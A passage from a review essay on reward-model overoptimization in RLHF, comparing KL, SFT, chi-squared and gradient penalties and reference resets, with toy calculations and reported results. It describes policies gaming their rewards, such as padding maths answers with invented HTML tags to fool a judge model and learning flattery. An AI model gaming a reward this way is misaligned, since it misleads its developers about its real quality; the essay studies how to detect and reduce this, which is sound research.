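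Changes to the proxy did move the gold curve in these experiments. Larger reward models and more comparisons both helped, although with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons even a large reward model learned almost nothing. Training on the same comparisons for four epochs did not improve the gold score. The RL law also implies that collecting new comparisons and retraining the proxy during a run could raise the final gold reward. Dividing the run into $k$ equal stretches and retraining the proxy for each raises it by $\beta_{\text{RL}}\,d\log k$, provided the coefficients stay constant and the distances add across stretches. A 6B policy gained less than the 1.2B policy because it started from a higher gold score, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL and the proxy-gold gap was almost the same.

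### What the KL penalty did

Gao and colleagues trained a 1.2B policy against a 1.2B proxy several times, varying only the penalty's weight. At every weight, gold reward followed the same curve when plotted against the policy's KL distance from its starting point. A stronger penalty made the run settle earlier, at a shorter distance, so it affected gold reward the way early stopping does. A developer could have reached the same gold reward by training without the penalty and stopping at that distance.

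At a given distance, the penalized policies had higher proxy reward than the unpenalized ones but the same gold reward, so the gap between proxy and gold reward was strictly larger with the penalty. The researchers therefore set the penalty to zero in all their other RL experiments.

The higher proxy reward is not very surprising, because the closed-form optimum has, by construction, the highest proxy reward of any policy at its distance from the reference. A penalized run that settles near this optimum should therefore collect more proxy reward per nat than an unpenalized run that passes the same distance while moving toward a different policy. It is harder to explain why none of the extra reward reflects real improvement. In the forum discussion of the paper, one of the researchers guessed that penalized runs need many more steps to cover the same distance and that the extra steps add some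 exploitation. This exploitation might disappear with a good enough reward model, the researcher suggested.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) concludes from the proxy scores that policies trained with the penalty must have learned something different from early-stopped policies, even though the difference does not affect the gold model's scores. A commenter on the forum asked how similar the two kinds of policy were, but the researchers did not have the data.

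How well this supports the weak claim depends on how the policies are compared. After the same number of training steps, a penalized policy has drifted less, so it has the higher gold reward if both runs are past the peak. At the same distance from the initial policy, it has a larger gap between proxy and gold reward, and no more gold reward. In this setting, a stopping rule would have done at least as much for gold reward as the penalties did, but this does not show that penalties are useless.

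The paper gives a serious caveat, that the result "could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters". In the comments on Leo Gao's Alignment Forum post announcing the paper, the researchers say they are less confident in this finding than in the others. They had some evidence that other hyperparameters did not produce the same behaviour, though they had also seen it in other environments. The researchers do not know why the indirect constraint from PPO's clipping seemed to cause less overoptimization than the explicit penalty. Later results are mixed. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found similar reward hacking at every penalty weight from 0 to 0.1, while *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that periodically resetting the reference model did better than weakening the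 penalty.

The synthetic set-up can miss some overoptimization. The gold model is another neural network, built in the same way as the proxies, so it probably shares some of their mistakes, and shared mistakes don't show up as a gap between their scores. The conference version of the paper therefore describes the measured overoptimization as a lower bound, and predicts that the underestimate will get worse as the proxy approaches the gold model in size. The gap also doesn't reflect errors in the human judgments used to train the gold model.

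Gao and colleagues appear not to have used a pretraining loss. For every setting except the KL penalty, they refer readers to a table in their Appendix C, which lists eight hyperparameters, none of them a coefficient for a pretraining loss. They do say that their setting is the same as InstructGPT's, which leaves a little doubt, but their description of it covers prompts, responses and rewards and never mentions pretraining text. The paper therefore tested only one auxiliary loss, the KL penalty, and doesn't show that auxiliary losses in general fail to prevent overoptimization, though people sometimes cite it as evidence for that. It also reports no capability benchmarks, so it cannot show whether restoring benchmark scores hides overoptimization.

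It does give the strong claim some support, but for a smaller and different kind of concealment. With the penalty on, someone watching proxy reward during training would see a higher score, while the gold reward would be no better.

### The SFT term and unlucky comparisons

The evidence about the SFT term is a proof. *Sail into the Headwind* (Rashidinejad and Tian, 2024) studies methods such as DPO that learn from a fixed set of comparisons. It considers errors that arise when the dataset contains very few comparisons for some responses. A poor response may then win by luck and look better than it is, or a good one may lose by luck and look worse.

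Rashidinejad and Tian construct examples with three possible responses and true rewards between 0 and 1. In the first kind, the data cover the best response well and a bad response hardly at all, and the bad one happens to win its comparison. They prove that there are cases like this in which, for any positive penalty weight, DPO has at least a 10 percent chance of earning a true reward more than 0.15 below that of the best available policy. The best policy in these cases lies at a bounded distance from the reference. DPO's implicit KL penalty keeps the model close to the reference, but this does not help, because DPO's reliance on the misleading comparison does not depend on that distance.

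The second kind involves the SFT term. Suppose the initial model is already the best available policy and gives high probability to a good response that the dataset barely covers. Even if that response is better than its rival by a full point of reward, it loses a comparison 27 percent of the time under the Bradley–Terry model. When it loses, DPO lowers its probability. The SFT term raises the probability of the preferred answer in the dataset, which here is the worse one, so it shifts the policy in the same wrong direction. The proof gives a loss of more than 0.1 in true reward for every weight on the SFT term, including zero, again with a probability of at least 10 percent.

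This supports the weak claim only narrowly. The theorem proves that bad cases exist but not how common they are. The damage also comes from a good answer that the data underrate, rather than a bad one that the policy has learned to exploit. The first result does not cover DPO with the SFT term, so the proof does not rule out that the term helps against lucky bad answers.

### A toy example for the pretraining loss

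A small calculation shows how exploitation could continue unchanged under the pretraining loss. In it, the policy chooses among three responses to a prompt. The good response has a gold reward of 1 and a proxy reward of 1. An empty response has 0 on both. The third response exploits an error in the reward model and has a gold reward of −1 and a proxy reward of 3. The reference model gives the first two a probability of 0.4995 each and the exploit 0.001.

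The optimal policy multiplies each reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales, as in the closed-form solution. With $\beta=1$ the three products are $0.4995\times2.718=1.358$, then $0.4995$, and $0.001\times20.09=0.020$. Their sum is 1.877, so the policy gives the good response with probability 0.72 and the exploit with probability 0.011. Repeating this for weaker penalties gives:

| Penalty weight β | P(good) | P(empty) | P(exploit) | KL (nats) | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
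|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| reference model | 0.4995 | 0.4995 | 0.001 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.72 | 0.27 | 0.011 | 0.13 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.11 | 0.088 | 0.61 | 1.07 | 0.72 |
| 0.3 | 0.38 | 0.01 | 0.60 | 3.71 | 2.19 | −0.22 |

Proxy reward rises from each row to the next. Gold reward is about the same at $\beta=1$ and $\beta=0.5$, but it peaks between them, reaching 0.76 at about $\beta=0.64$, so the policy in the third row is already past the peak. The proxy-gold gap is always four times the probability of the exploit, because the exploit is the only response the reward model scores incorrectly.

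The collapse is sudden because the odds of the exploit grow exponentially in $1/\beta$. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on image-generation models, gives the ratio of two outputs' probabilities under this optimum. Here the ratio of exploit to good response is $\frac{0.001}{0.4995}\,e^{2/\beta}$. The small first factor keeps this ratio below 1 until $\beta$ falls to about 0.32. Below that, the exploit is more probable than the good response and gold reward is negative. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the policy produces only the exploit. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (2024), which analyses the same kind of table with a separate entry for each response, treats the policy's performance at this limit as a good indicator of whether overoptimization will occur during training.

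The KL column also shows why distance is a poor proxy for quality. At 0.61 nats, the policy in the table has a gold reward of 0.72. A policy trained on gold reward could move equally far and reach about 0.98 by shifting probability from the empty response to the good one. As *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) points out, the penalty limits how much the policy changes but not in which direction.

Now add the pretraining loss, and suppose that the policy's behaviour on pretraining text is separate from its behaviour on prompts, so that one set of parameters governs the text and another the responses. The objective becomes a sum of two parts with no parameters in common:

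$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[r]-\beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})}_{\text{responses to prompts}}\;+\;\gamma\,\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D_{\text{pretrain}}}[\log\pi(z)]}_{\text{pretraining text}}$$

Training can maximize each part independently, so changing $\gamma$ doesn't change any number in the table. With $\beta=0.3$ and a very large $\gamma$, the policy would predict web pages as well as the base model, and would presumably do well on any test that reads like a web page, but it would still exploit the reward model on 60 percent of prompts. Benchmark scores would be unrelated to exploitation.

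### Shared parameters

Real language models use the same weights to produce both kinds of text, unlike the toy model. In InstructGPT, the reward on validation prompts fell as $\gamma$ rose, whereas in the toy model it could not have changed.

Training on ordinary text could either reduce reward exploitation or encourage it. Lambert's list of the usual signs that a policy is gaming its reward includes repetition of rare tokens that happen to score well, and verbose, confident-sounding answers. Training on ordinary text should make strings of rare tokens less probable. But confident verbosity is common on the web, so there is no similar reason to expect this training to discourage it, and it might even encourage it. Popular misconceptions returned on TruthfulQA with the smallest PPO-ptx model, which suggests that the training can do harm as well as good.

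*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) provides some evidence on how much sharing parameters can matter. It uses reinforcement learning with a program that checks answers instead of a reward model, and compares a policy whose parameters serve all prompts with one that has separate parameters for each prompt. Sharing suppressed reward hacking in some conditions and amplified it in others. Under plain gradient descent, the shared policy's hacking rate ranged from 5 percent to 100 percent across the conditions tested, and its accuracy ranged from 93 percent to zero, while the policy with separate parameters always hacked less often than its base model. These results concern sharing between prompts, not between prompts and pretraining text, but such a wide range makes it hard to be confident that a second loss on the same weights will leave exploitation unchanged.

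So the toy example isn't enough to establish the weak claim. The calculation can't show whether the pretraining loss incidentally reduces exploitation in a real network; that has to be tested empirically.

### Unrepaired is not the same as concealed

Even if the extra terms leave reward exploitation in place, their defenders have a good reply to the stronger claim that the terms hide it. Failing to fix a problem doesn't hide it. The terms would hide exploitation only if someone took the capabilities they preserve as evidence that the model wasn't exploiting the reward.

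InstructGPT's developers did not intend the pretraining loss to address problems with the reward model, and later descriptions of the method, such as *A Survey on Responsible Generative AI* (2024), distinguish the purpose of this loss from that of the KL penalty. The developers also used human ratings to judge the quality of answers. The model trained with the pretraining loss but without the KL penalty was rated poorly, so the pretraining loss did not hide that model's problems, whatever they were, from the raters.

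Researchers who want to detect exploitation don't usually use capability benchmarks either. Wang and colleagues tabulate thirteen detection methods, including stress tests of the reward model, probes of the network's internal activations and comparisons of whole sequences of actions, but no general tests of ability. The table covers only research proposals, though, and developers in a hurry may well check less. OpenAI released the flattering GPT-4o update after it did well on offline benchmarks, which suggests that good scores can reassure people about faults the tests don't measure. This doesn't show that an auxiliary loss produced those scores.

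Developers' reliance on the KL distance is easier to document. Wang and colleagues note that developers use it both as a penalty and as a measure of how training is going, and they object that it doesn't show the direction of drift. For example, a policy can take on a flattering tone with very little increase in KL. A penalty keeps the KL distance low by design, so here the strong claim at least concerns a number that people watch. But in Gao and colleagues' runs, the misleading number was the proxy reward. The KL distance remained reliable in one important respect, since a given distance corresponded to the same gold reward with or without the penalty.

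For benchmarks, the strong claim holds only if a developer would have stopped when the scores fell. Ouyang and colleagues are the obvious candidates, but they did not stop. They interpreted the fall as an alignment tax and changed the objective to remove it. Exploitation may not affect capability benchmarks at all. If it did cause part of the fall, they made their mistake when they interpreted the scores, before they added the extra term.

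## The view that a well-chosen term reduces the exploitation itself

Some researchers argue that the right extra term reduces exploitation itself, rather than only preserving capabilities or hiding the exploitation. The term reduces how much the policy gains from exploiting errors in the reward, so gold reward rises. The ordinary KL penalty is poorly suited to this because it doesn't account for the direction of drift. A more targeted term requires some information about where the errors are.

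Three proposals rely on different clues: how well people's comparisons support a given reward, how rarely the reference model produces a given response, and how abruptly the reward changes when the policy changes slightly.

### The SFT term as pessimism

A finite set of comparisons never singles out one reward function. Many functions fit the comparisons about equally well and disagree about responses that nobody compared. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, therefore judge a policy by the least favourable reward function that still fits the data reasonably well, and look for the policy that does best on this test:

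$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{r}\;\Big\{\eta\;\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)-r(x,y_0)-\beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\big]+L(r)\Big\}$$

Here $y$ is a response from the policy and $y_0$ is a response from a fixed baseline policy. The formula needs a baseline because comparisons reveal only differences in reward. $L(r)$ measures how badly the reward function fits the comparisons under the Bradley–Terry model. The inner minimization favors reward functions that give the policy a low score and fit the comparisons well, and the weight $\eta$ sets the balance between the two.

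If nobody has compared a strange response with any other, a reward function can score it very low without fitting the data any worse, so a policy that produces it does badly on the test. If people have preferred a response many times, a reward function that scores it low fits the data badly, so a policy that produces it keeps most of its score.

Nobody can search over all reward functions while training a language model, but Liu and colleagues show that the problem reduces to a simple loss. They first swap the order of the maximum and the minimum. For any fixed reward function, the inner problem is then the familiar one of maximizing reward minus a KL penalty. Its solution is the closed-form optimum $\pi_r$, with normalizing factor $Z_r(x)$, and the value it reaches is $\beta\log Z_r(x)$. That leaves

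$$\min_{r}\;\Big\{\eta\;\mathbb{E}\big[\beta\log Z_r(x)-r(x,y_0)\big]+L(r)\Big\}$$

The next step uses the identity behind DPO, which expresses the reward through its optimal policy:

$$r(x,y_0)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y_0\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_0\mid x)}+\beta\log Z_r(x)$$

After substitution the two $\log Z_r(x)$ terms cancel, and the reference probability of $y_0$ is a constant that training can ignore. $L(r)$ depends only on differences between rewards for the same prompt, so it turns into the DPO loss. Training then minimizes

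$$-\,\eta\beta\;\mathbb{E}\big[\log\pi(y_0\mid x)\big]+L_{\text{DPO}}(\pi)$$

If the preferred responses in the dataset serve as the baseline, the first part is the SFT term with weight $\alpha=\eta\beta$, but without the division by length. This term expresses pessimism about responses that the comparisons don't support, even though it looks like plain imitation. Liu and colleagues call the method regularized preference optimization.

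Three responses, a, b and c, with true rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, illustrate the effect. The reference model gives a and b with probability 0.45 each and c with probability 0.1, and the dataset holds a single comparison, in which a beat b. The DPO loss depends only on the ratio of b's probability to a's, so it reaches its minimum when b has probability zero. A policy that gives a half the time and c the other half therefore minimizes the loss, as does one that always gives a. With the SFT term, only the policy that always gives a minimizes the loss.

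The derivation doesn't carry over to the pretraining loss. It works because $y_0$ is a response to a prompt in the preference problem, so it has a reward and shares the factor $Z_r(x)$ with the policy's own responses. Web text isn't a response to a prompt, and nobody has compared it with alternative responses. The theorem therefore gives no reason to think that mixing in pretraining text reduces exploitation, even though both terms are next-token losses.

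### What the comparisons have to cover

The guarantee limits how far the trained policy's true reward can fall below that of any chosen target policy. With high probability, the gap is at most of order $C^2/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of comparisons and $C$ measures how well they cover the target. For each candidate reward function, the average amount by which it overstates or understates the target's advantage over the baseline is divided by its typical error on the pairs in the dataset, and $C$ is the largest of these ratios. If $C$ is small, a reward function with little error on the dataset can't be far off on the target's advantage.

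For example, if the target and the baseline together produce no pair of responses more than fifty times as often as the dataset contains it, $C$ is at most 50. The data need to cover only the target, so they can contain few of the bad responses that a policy exploits.

This helps reconcile the theorem with the bad cases Rashidinejad and Tian constructed. When a bad response wins by luck, the data still cover the best response well, so Liu and colleagues' guarantee applies and the SFT term should help once there are enough data. When the best policy relies on a good response that the data hardly cover, $C$ is very large and the guarantee becomes so weak that it is almost useless, which is consistent with the proof that no weight on the SFT term prevents the loss.

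The coverage condition is also the proposal's main weakness. Developers often want RLHF to produce answers better than any in the dataset. The dataset poorly covers a policy that gives such answers, so pessimism may hold the model back from real improvements as well as spurious ones. The theory does relax the pessimism as data accumulate, because it sets $\eta$ and $\beta$ each in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$, so the weight on the SFT term shrinks like $1/N$.

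The numerical guarantee is loose because it contains the factor $(1+e^R)^2$, where $R$ is the largest possible reward. If rewards run from 0 to 5, that factor exceeds 22,000. Even with perfect coverage, it then takes more than seven million comparisons to bring the bound below 5, which is the most that one policy can trail another. Swapping the maximum and minimum also requires a well-behaved class of reward functions, such as a convex one. Linear reward models qualify, but the rewards a large neural network can represent may not.

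### Evidence for the pessimistic SFT term

Liu and colleagues repeated the training of two public chat models of about 7B parameters, called Zephyr beta and Zephyr gemma, with and without the SFT term. They set $\eta$ to 0.005 and kept the other settings the same. GPT-4 then judged the answers on two benchmarks, MT-Bench, which scores conversations from 1 to 10, and AlpacaEval 2.0, which measures how often a model's answer beats GPT-4's after a correction for length:

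| | DPO | DPO with SFT term |
|---|---|---|
| Beta, MT-Bench | 7.28 | 7.38 |
| Beta, AlpacaEval 2.0 | 21.2% | 23.3% |
| Gemma, MT-Bench | 7.69 | 7.92 |
| Gemma, AlpacaEval 2.0 | 15.4% | 15.5% |

The changes are all in the right direction but small. On 150 held-out prompts from the training distribution, the versions with the SFT term beat plain DPO 56 percent of the time for beta and 54 percent for gemma. With so few prompts, the standard error is about four percentage points, so neither result differs clearly from an even split.

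The experiments provide even less evidence about exploitation, so for now the case for the SFT term rests more on the theorem than on the measurements. Liu and colleagues treat the falling probability of preferred responses under DPO as a consequence of overoptimization, and show that it stays notably higher with the SFT term. But the SFT term trains the model to make those responses probable, so it would raise their probability whether or not it reduced exploitation. Curves of proxy and gold reward during training would be better evidence.

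### Correlated proxies

A developer picks a proxy reward because it seems to track what people want on the behaviour the developer has in mind. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) formalizes this by defining an acceptable proxy as one that has a positive correlation, $\rho$, with the true reward over the reference model's responses. It defines reward hacking as a case where a policy optimized for such a proxy earns less true reward than the reference model does.

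Hacking in this sense is more severe than overoptimization. In the earlier example with a good, an empty and an exploitative response, the policy at $\beta=0.5$ has overoptimized without hacking, because it still does better than the reference model. At $\beta=0.3$ it does worse than the reference model, so it is hacking.

Correlation yields a guarantee in a few steps. Rescale both rewards so that each has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 over the reference model's responses. The proxy then equals $\rho$ times the true reward plus an error that is uncorrelated with it, and that error has variance $1-\rho^2$. When a policy raises the proxy, it must have raised the true reward, the error or both. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, no policy can raise the average error by more than $\sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}$, where

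$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}-1\right]$$

is the chi-squared divergence. Whatever proxy gain remains must be real:

$$\frac{\text{gain in true reward}}{\sigma_{\text{true}}}\;\ge\;\frac{1}{\rho}\left(\frac{\text{gain in proxy reward}}{\sigma_{\text{proxy}}}-\sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})}\right)$$

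The developer can't see the left side but can maximize the right side. That amounts to maximizing the proxy reward minus $\lambda\sqrt{\chi^2}$, with the weight $\lambda=\sigma_{\text{proxy}}\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$. A correlation of 0.9 calls for a weight of 0.44 standard deviations of the proxy, a correlation of 0.99 for 0.14, and a perfect proxy for no penalty at all. (The bound needs the proxy to have finite variance under the reference model, which rules out errors with very heavy tails.)

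### Why chi-squared is harder on rare exploits

KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ over the policy's responses, whereas chi-squared divergence averages the ratio itself and subtracts one. If the reference model gives an exploitative response 0.1 percent of the time and the trained policy gives it 60 percent of the time, the ratio is 600 and its logarithm is 6.4. A good response that the reference model gives half the time can at most double in probability, for a ratio of 2 and a logarithm of 0.69. The KL penalty is therefore about nine times as large for each exploitative response as for each good one, while the chi-squared penalty is about six hundred times as large (599 against 1).

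The effect on the three-response example is large. The reward model overrates the exploit by 4 points, yet the correlation between proxy and gold reward is 0.97 because the reference model hardly ever gives that response. The suggested weight is 0.13. The best policy under the chi-squared penalty gives the good response 98 percent of the time and the exploit 2 percent, for a gold reward of 0.96. No weight on the KL penalty yields a gold reward above 0.76. The chi-squared policy has moved about 0.7 nats in KL divergence, not much farther than the policy at $\beta=0.5$, but it has moved toward the good response.

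The recipe's weakness, which the example also shows, is that the developer has to know $\rho$. Suppose they estimate it from careful human ratings of 500 responses from the reference model. There is about a 61 percent chance that none of the 500 is the exploit. In that case the proxy and the ratings agree perfectly, the estimated correlation is 1, and the formula sets the penalty to zero. The policy then gives the exploit every time. A developer who distrusts the estimate can choose a larger weight, but can no longer use the guarantee to decide how much larger it should be.

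Chi-squared penalizes an error that is already common much like any other ordinary response. If the reference model flatters users in a fifth of its replies, for example, flattery can become at most five times as frequent. Such an error does lower the correlation, so the suggested weight rises, but a larger weight holds back good changes as well as bad ones.

Sometimes the penalty prevents any improvement. For every correlation strictly between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct a case in which some policy would improve both rewards, but no policy makes the lower bound positive. Maximizing the bound then leaves the reference model unchanged, which is safe but brings no improvement. They therefore rely on experiments to show that the bound leaves room for improvement in practice.

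### The comparison across five environments

Four of the five environments involve long sequences of actions, in which small changes can add up. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, for example, the proxy reward includes the cost of insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step stays close to the reference policy's actions but drives the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore also penalize divergence between occupancy measures, which describe how often a policy reaches each situation and what it does there. In RLHF, an episode is a single response, so penalizing occupancy divergence is the same as penalizing action divergence.

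The other simulations have proxies with similar gaps. In the traffic simulation, the proxy is average speed and the true goal is short commutes. Without a penalty, the policy blocks the on-ramps so that cars already on the highway can go faster. In the pandemic simulation, the proxy leaves out the political cost of some decisions. In a small gridworld, a robot gets proxy reward for watering tomatoes, but also for standing in a sprinkler, because all the tomatoes appear watered from there.

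For RLHF, a large reward model supplied the gold reward and a smaller one supplied the proxy. The table gives the median true reward over five random seeds, using the best weight for each penalty. Traffic and glucose scores are in thousands, and higher is better for all scores.

| | Reference policy | No penalty | KL, actions | Chi-squared, actions | KL, occupancy | Chi-squared, occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
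| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Gridworld | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.24 | 6.86 | 9.17 |
| RLHF | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | same | same |

Without a penalty, the policy hacked its reward in all five environments. In most of them, measuring occupancy instead of actions gave the biggest improvement over the ordinary penalty. Switching from KL to chi-squared mattered much less, except in the gridworld. When the penalty applied only to the states the policy reached, KL did better than chi-squared in the pandemic environment (−10.24 against −10.68).

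The RLHF row is the most relevant here and the least impressive. The chi-squared penalty raised the true reward by 0.57 over the reference model, and the KL penalty raised it by 0.44. The standard deviation across seeds was 0.07 for chi-squared but 0.27 for KL, about twice the difference between the two penalties' gains. Both penalties prevented the collapse to 9.16, so the experiment gives much clearer support for using a penalty than for changing its form.

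Laidlaw and colleagues also chose the best weight for each penalty using the true reward, which a developer can't see. The chi-squared penalty seemed to work over a wider range of weights, which may be its main practical advantage. The main comparison doesn't include an unpenalized run that was stopped early, although Gao and colleagues found that early stopping did as well as a KL penalty. Laidlaw and colleagues also left out a run trained directly on the large reward model used as the gold reward, because a policy could hack that model too, given enough optimization.

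### Flat optima

The last proposal looks for trouble in the shape of the reward around the policy. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* suggests that exploits often sit on narrow peaks. A judge model might give a wrong answer full marks because of one odd piece of formatting, for instance, and the score would drop if the formatting changed. A genuinely good answer should keep most of its score when the wording changes a little. The researchers therefore subtract the squared length of the policy gradient from the objective:

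$$\max_\pi\; J(\pi)-\kappa\,\|\nabla J(\pi)\|^2$$

where $J$ is the average proxy reward and $\kappa$ a weight. The gradient is zero at the top of any peak, but the sides of a narrow peak are steep, so the penalty steers training toward broad ones.

The theory links the gradient penalty to the accuracy of the reward model. The penalty favours policies whose reward hardly changes when their parameters change, and such policies rarely produce similar responses with very different proxy rewards. If the true reward changes only gradually between similar responses, any large jump in the proxy must be an error. Suppose the true rewards of two similar responses differ by at most 0.5, but the reward model scores them more than 2 apart. People would choose the higher-scored response at most 62 percent of the time, while the reward model predicts at least 88 percent. The more often the policy produces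 such pairs, the higher the reward model's loss on that policy's responses.

Computing the penalty requires a second gradient. The researchers shift the parameters slightly along the first gradient, compute the gradient again on the same responses, and use the difference between the two. In their mathematics runs, this lengthened each update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, but generating the responses takes more than seven seconds, so the added time hardly matters.

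### Reference resets

The researchers also found a way to reach flat regions indirectly, by changing how they use the KL penalty. In this method, called reference resets, the current policy becomes the new reference model every few hundred steps. At first sight that should only weaken the penalty. If every round reached its optimum, the policy after $k$ rounds would be

$$\pi_k(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{k\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

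which is also the optimum for the original reference model with a penalty of $\beta/k$. Five rounds at $\beta=0.3$ should therefore end in the same place as one long run at 0.06.

The result was different in a test where a 1B model summarized Reddit posts and an 8B reward model served as the gold model. The two runs had similar proxy rewards at the point where the formula predicts a match, but gold reward was significantly higher with resets. Lowering the penalty step by step in a single run helped, though not as much as resetting. According to the gold model, the 1B model's summaries beat the human-written ones 78.1 percent of the time with resets and 62.2 percent with a fixed penalty. Resets also helped a 2.8B and a 0.5B model, but not a 1.5B model that already had an 82.5 percent win rate.

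The proxy reward was similar and the gold reward was higher, so the gap between them was smaller. This is the most direct evidence in the three papers that changing the objective can reduce exploitation. It is less certain that flatness explains the reduction. Within each round, the gradient norm, the sensitivity to parameter changes and the reward model's loss all fell together, but many things change together during training. Better evidence is that a strong gradient penalty pushed the reward model's loss below its starting value, which neither a KL penalty nor resets did.

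### Results against a KL penalty

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* tests the explicit gradient penalty on Qwen 2.5 models in three settings. The first uses AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, and GPT-4.1 nano compared the models' answers with reference answers. The other two use GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. During training, a program checked the answers in one of these settings and a 1.5B language model graded them in the other. The table gives win rates for AlpacaFarm and the percentage of correct answers for GSM8K. The researchers did not report resets for GSM8K.

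| | No penalty | KL penalty | Reference resets | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm, 0.5B | 12.8 | 16.9 | 17.4 | 18.5 |
| AlpacaFarm, 1.5B | 21.7 | 27.6 | 27.1 | 29.2 |
| AlpacaFarm, 3B | 44.2 | 52.8 | 49.2 | 59.2 |
| GSM8K, program, 0.5B | 52.1 | 44.2 | – | 56.2 |
| GSM8K, program, 1.5B | 72.9 | 72.4 | – | 75.7 |
| GSM8K, judge model, 0.5B | 20.7 | 24.2 | – | 41.0 |
| GSM8K, judge model, 1.5B | 1.9 | 55.5 | – | 67.8 |

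The results with the judge model are the most convincing because the gold measure is whether the answer is correct, which doesn't depend on another model's preferences. Without a penalty, the judge's scores rose sharply while accuracy fell. The policy had learned to fill its answers with brackets and invented HTML tags, and the judge gave these answers high scores even though its prompt contained the correct solution. The 1.5B policy's accuracy dropped from 37.5 percent before training to 1.9 percent after, whereas with the gradient penalty it reached 67.8 percent.

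Part of that advantage may come from steadier training in general rather than from reduced exploitation. The gradient penalty also raised accuracy by three or four points when a program checked the answers, a setting with much less error to exploit. The researchers attribute this gain to the policy focusing less on the easy points for formatting. The gain was much larger with the judge model, 20 points at 0.5B, as one would expect if the penalty also reduced exploitation. The researchers did not tune the weight of either penalty for the mathematics tasks, so a better-chosen KL weight might narrow the gap.

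On AlpacaFarm, all the runs were stopped early based on their win rates, so better timing alone doesn't explain the gradient penalty's lead there. The lead is modest, though. In three repetitions of the whole 1.5B pipeline, the gradient penalty beat the KL penalty by 3.2, 1.6 and 1.7 points. Resets did best in the repetition with the most accurate reward model. The margin is wider in the 3B comparison, but that comparison included only two weights for the KL penalty and one for the gradient penalty.

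The AlpacaFarm win rates also depend on the judgment of GPT-4.1 nano, which labelled the comparisons used to train the reward models. If it is biased toward confident or long answers, the reward model will have learned the same bias, and a policy that exploits it will win more often, so the measured gains could include some exploitation. The summarization and mathematics results don't have this problem, although a reward model judged the summaries.

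The theory has gaps that the researchers acknowledge. It assumes that responses are points in a continuous space and that the policy's responses follow a Gaussian distribution around an average. But a language model produces discrete tokens, and there is no agreed measure of the distance between two answers. The theory also assumes that the true reward changes gradually, which is doubtful for mathematics because changing one digit can make a correct answer wrong.

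A more serious problem is that the argument does not rule out errors that are broad and flat. Flattery is a plausible example. A flattering reply stays flattering when reworded, and a reward model that overrates flattery would probably overrate most of the rewordings too, so the gradient penalty would do little to steer the policy away from it. The researchers did not see such a case in their experiments, but they warn that the penalty could then encourage reward hacking, and that a developer who monitored the gradient for signs of trouble could be misled.

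## Is the capability that benchmarks show as lost really lost?

Adding a pretraining loss is worthwhile only if RLHF really damages the model's capabilities. A lower benchmark score is weaker evidence of such damage than it seems, because a model can fail a test without having lost the ability it measures.

### Three readings of a lower score

Training may have overwritten the ability, so the weights that stored a fact or carried out a skill now do something else. Or the ability may be intact, but the model no longer applies it to that kind of prompt. For example, it might reply to a French sentence as if it were conversation instead of translating it. Or the model may answer correctly in a form that the scorer rejects. If the reference answer on SQuADv2 is "1648" and the policy writes "The treaty was signed in 1648", the overlap score is 0.33 instead of 1.

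These explanations predict different results when someone tries to bring the score back:

| | A clearer prompt, such as one with solved examples | Brief retraining on other old items | Regrading the same answers by content |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ability overwritten** | Little recovery | Little recovery | No change |
| **Access lost** | Recovery | Recovery | No change |
| **Format rejected** | Recovery if the prompt shows the format | Recovery | Recovery |

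The retraining test works best for facts. A model can't infer one person's birthday from another's, so if retraining on some birthdays brings back the rest, the model must still have had them. The test is less conclusive for translation, because retraining on a few sentences also teaches the model a little translation. Most of the losses reported for InstructGPT were losses of skill, which are harder to diagnose than losses of facts.

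### Forgetting as a wrong guess about the task

*Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference* (Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan, 2024) gives the best-known account of forgetting as lost access to a capability. According to Chen and colleagues' summary, a language model contains a mixture of ways to respond, and forgetting happens when it infers the wrong one from the prompt. A carefully chosen prompt can then restore the old performance.

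Suppose, using invented numbers, that the odds are initially 4 to 1 that a model will treat a bare French sentence as a translation exercise rather than as chat. Fine-tuning on conversations makes chat twenty times more likely relative to translation, so the odds of translation fall to 1 to 5, and the model translates only 17 percent of the time. If solved examples in the prompt then favour translation by a factor of 100, the odds rise to 20 to 1 and the model translates 95 percent of the time, even though its skill at translating has not changed at any point.

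### Facts that come back

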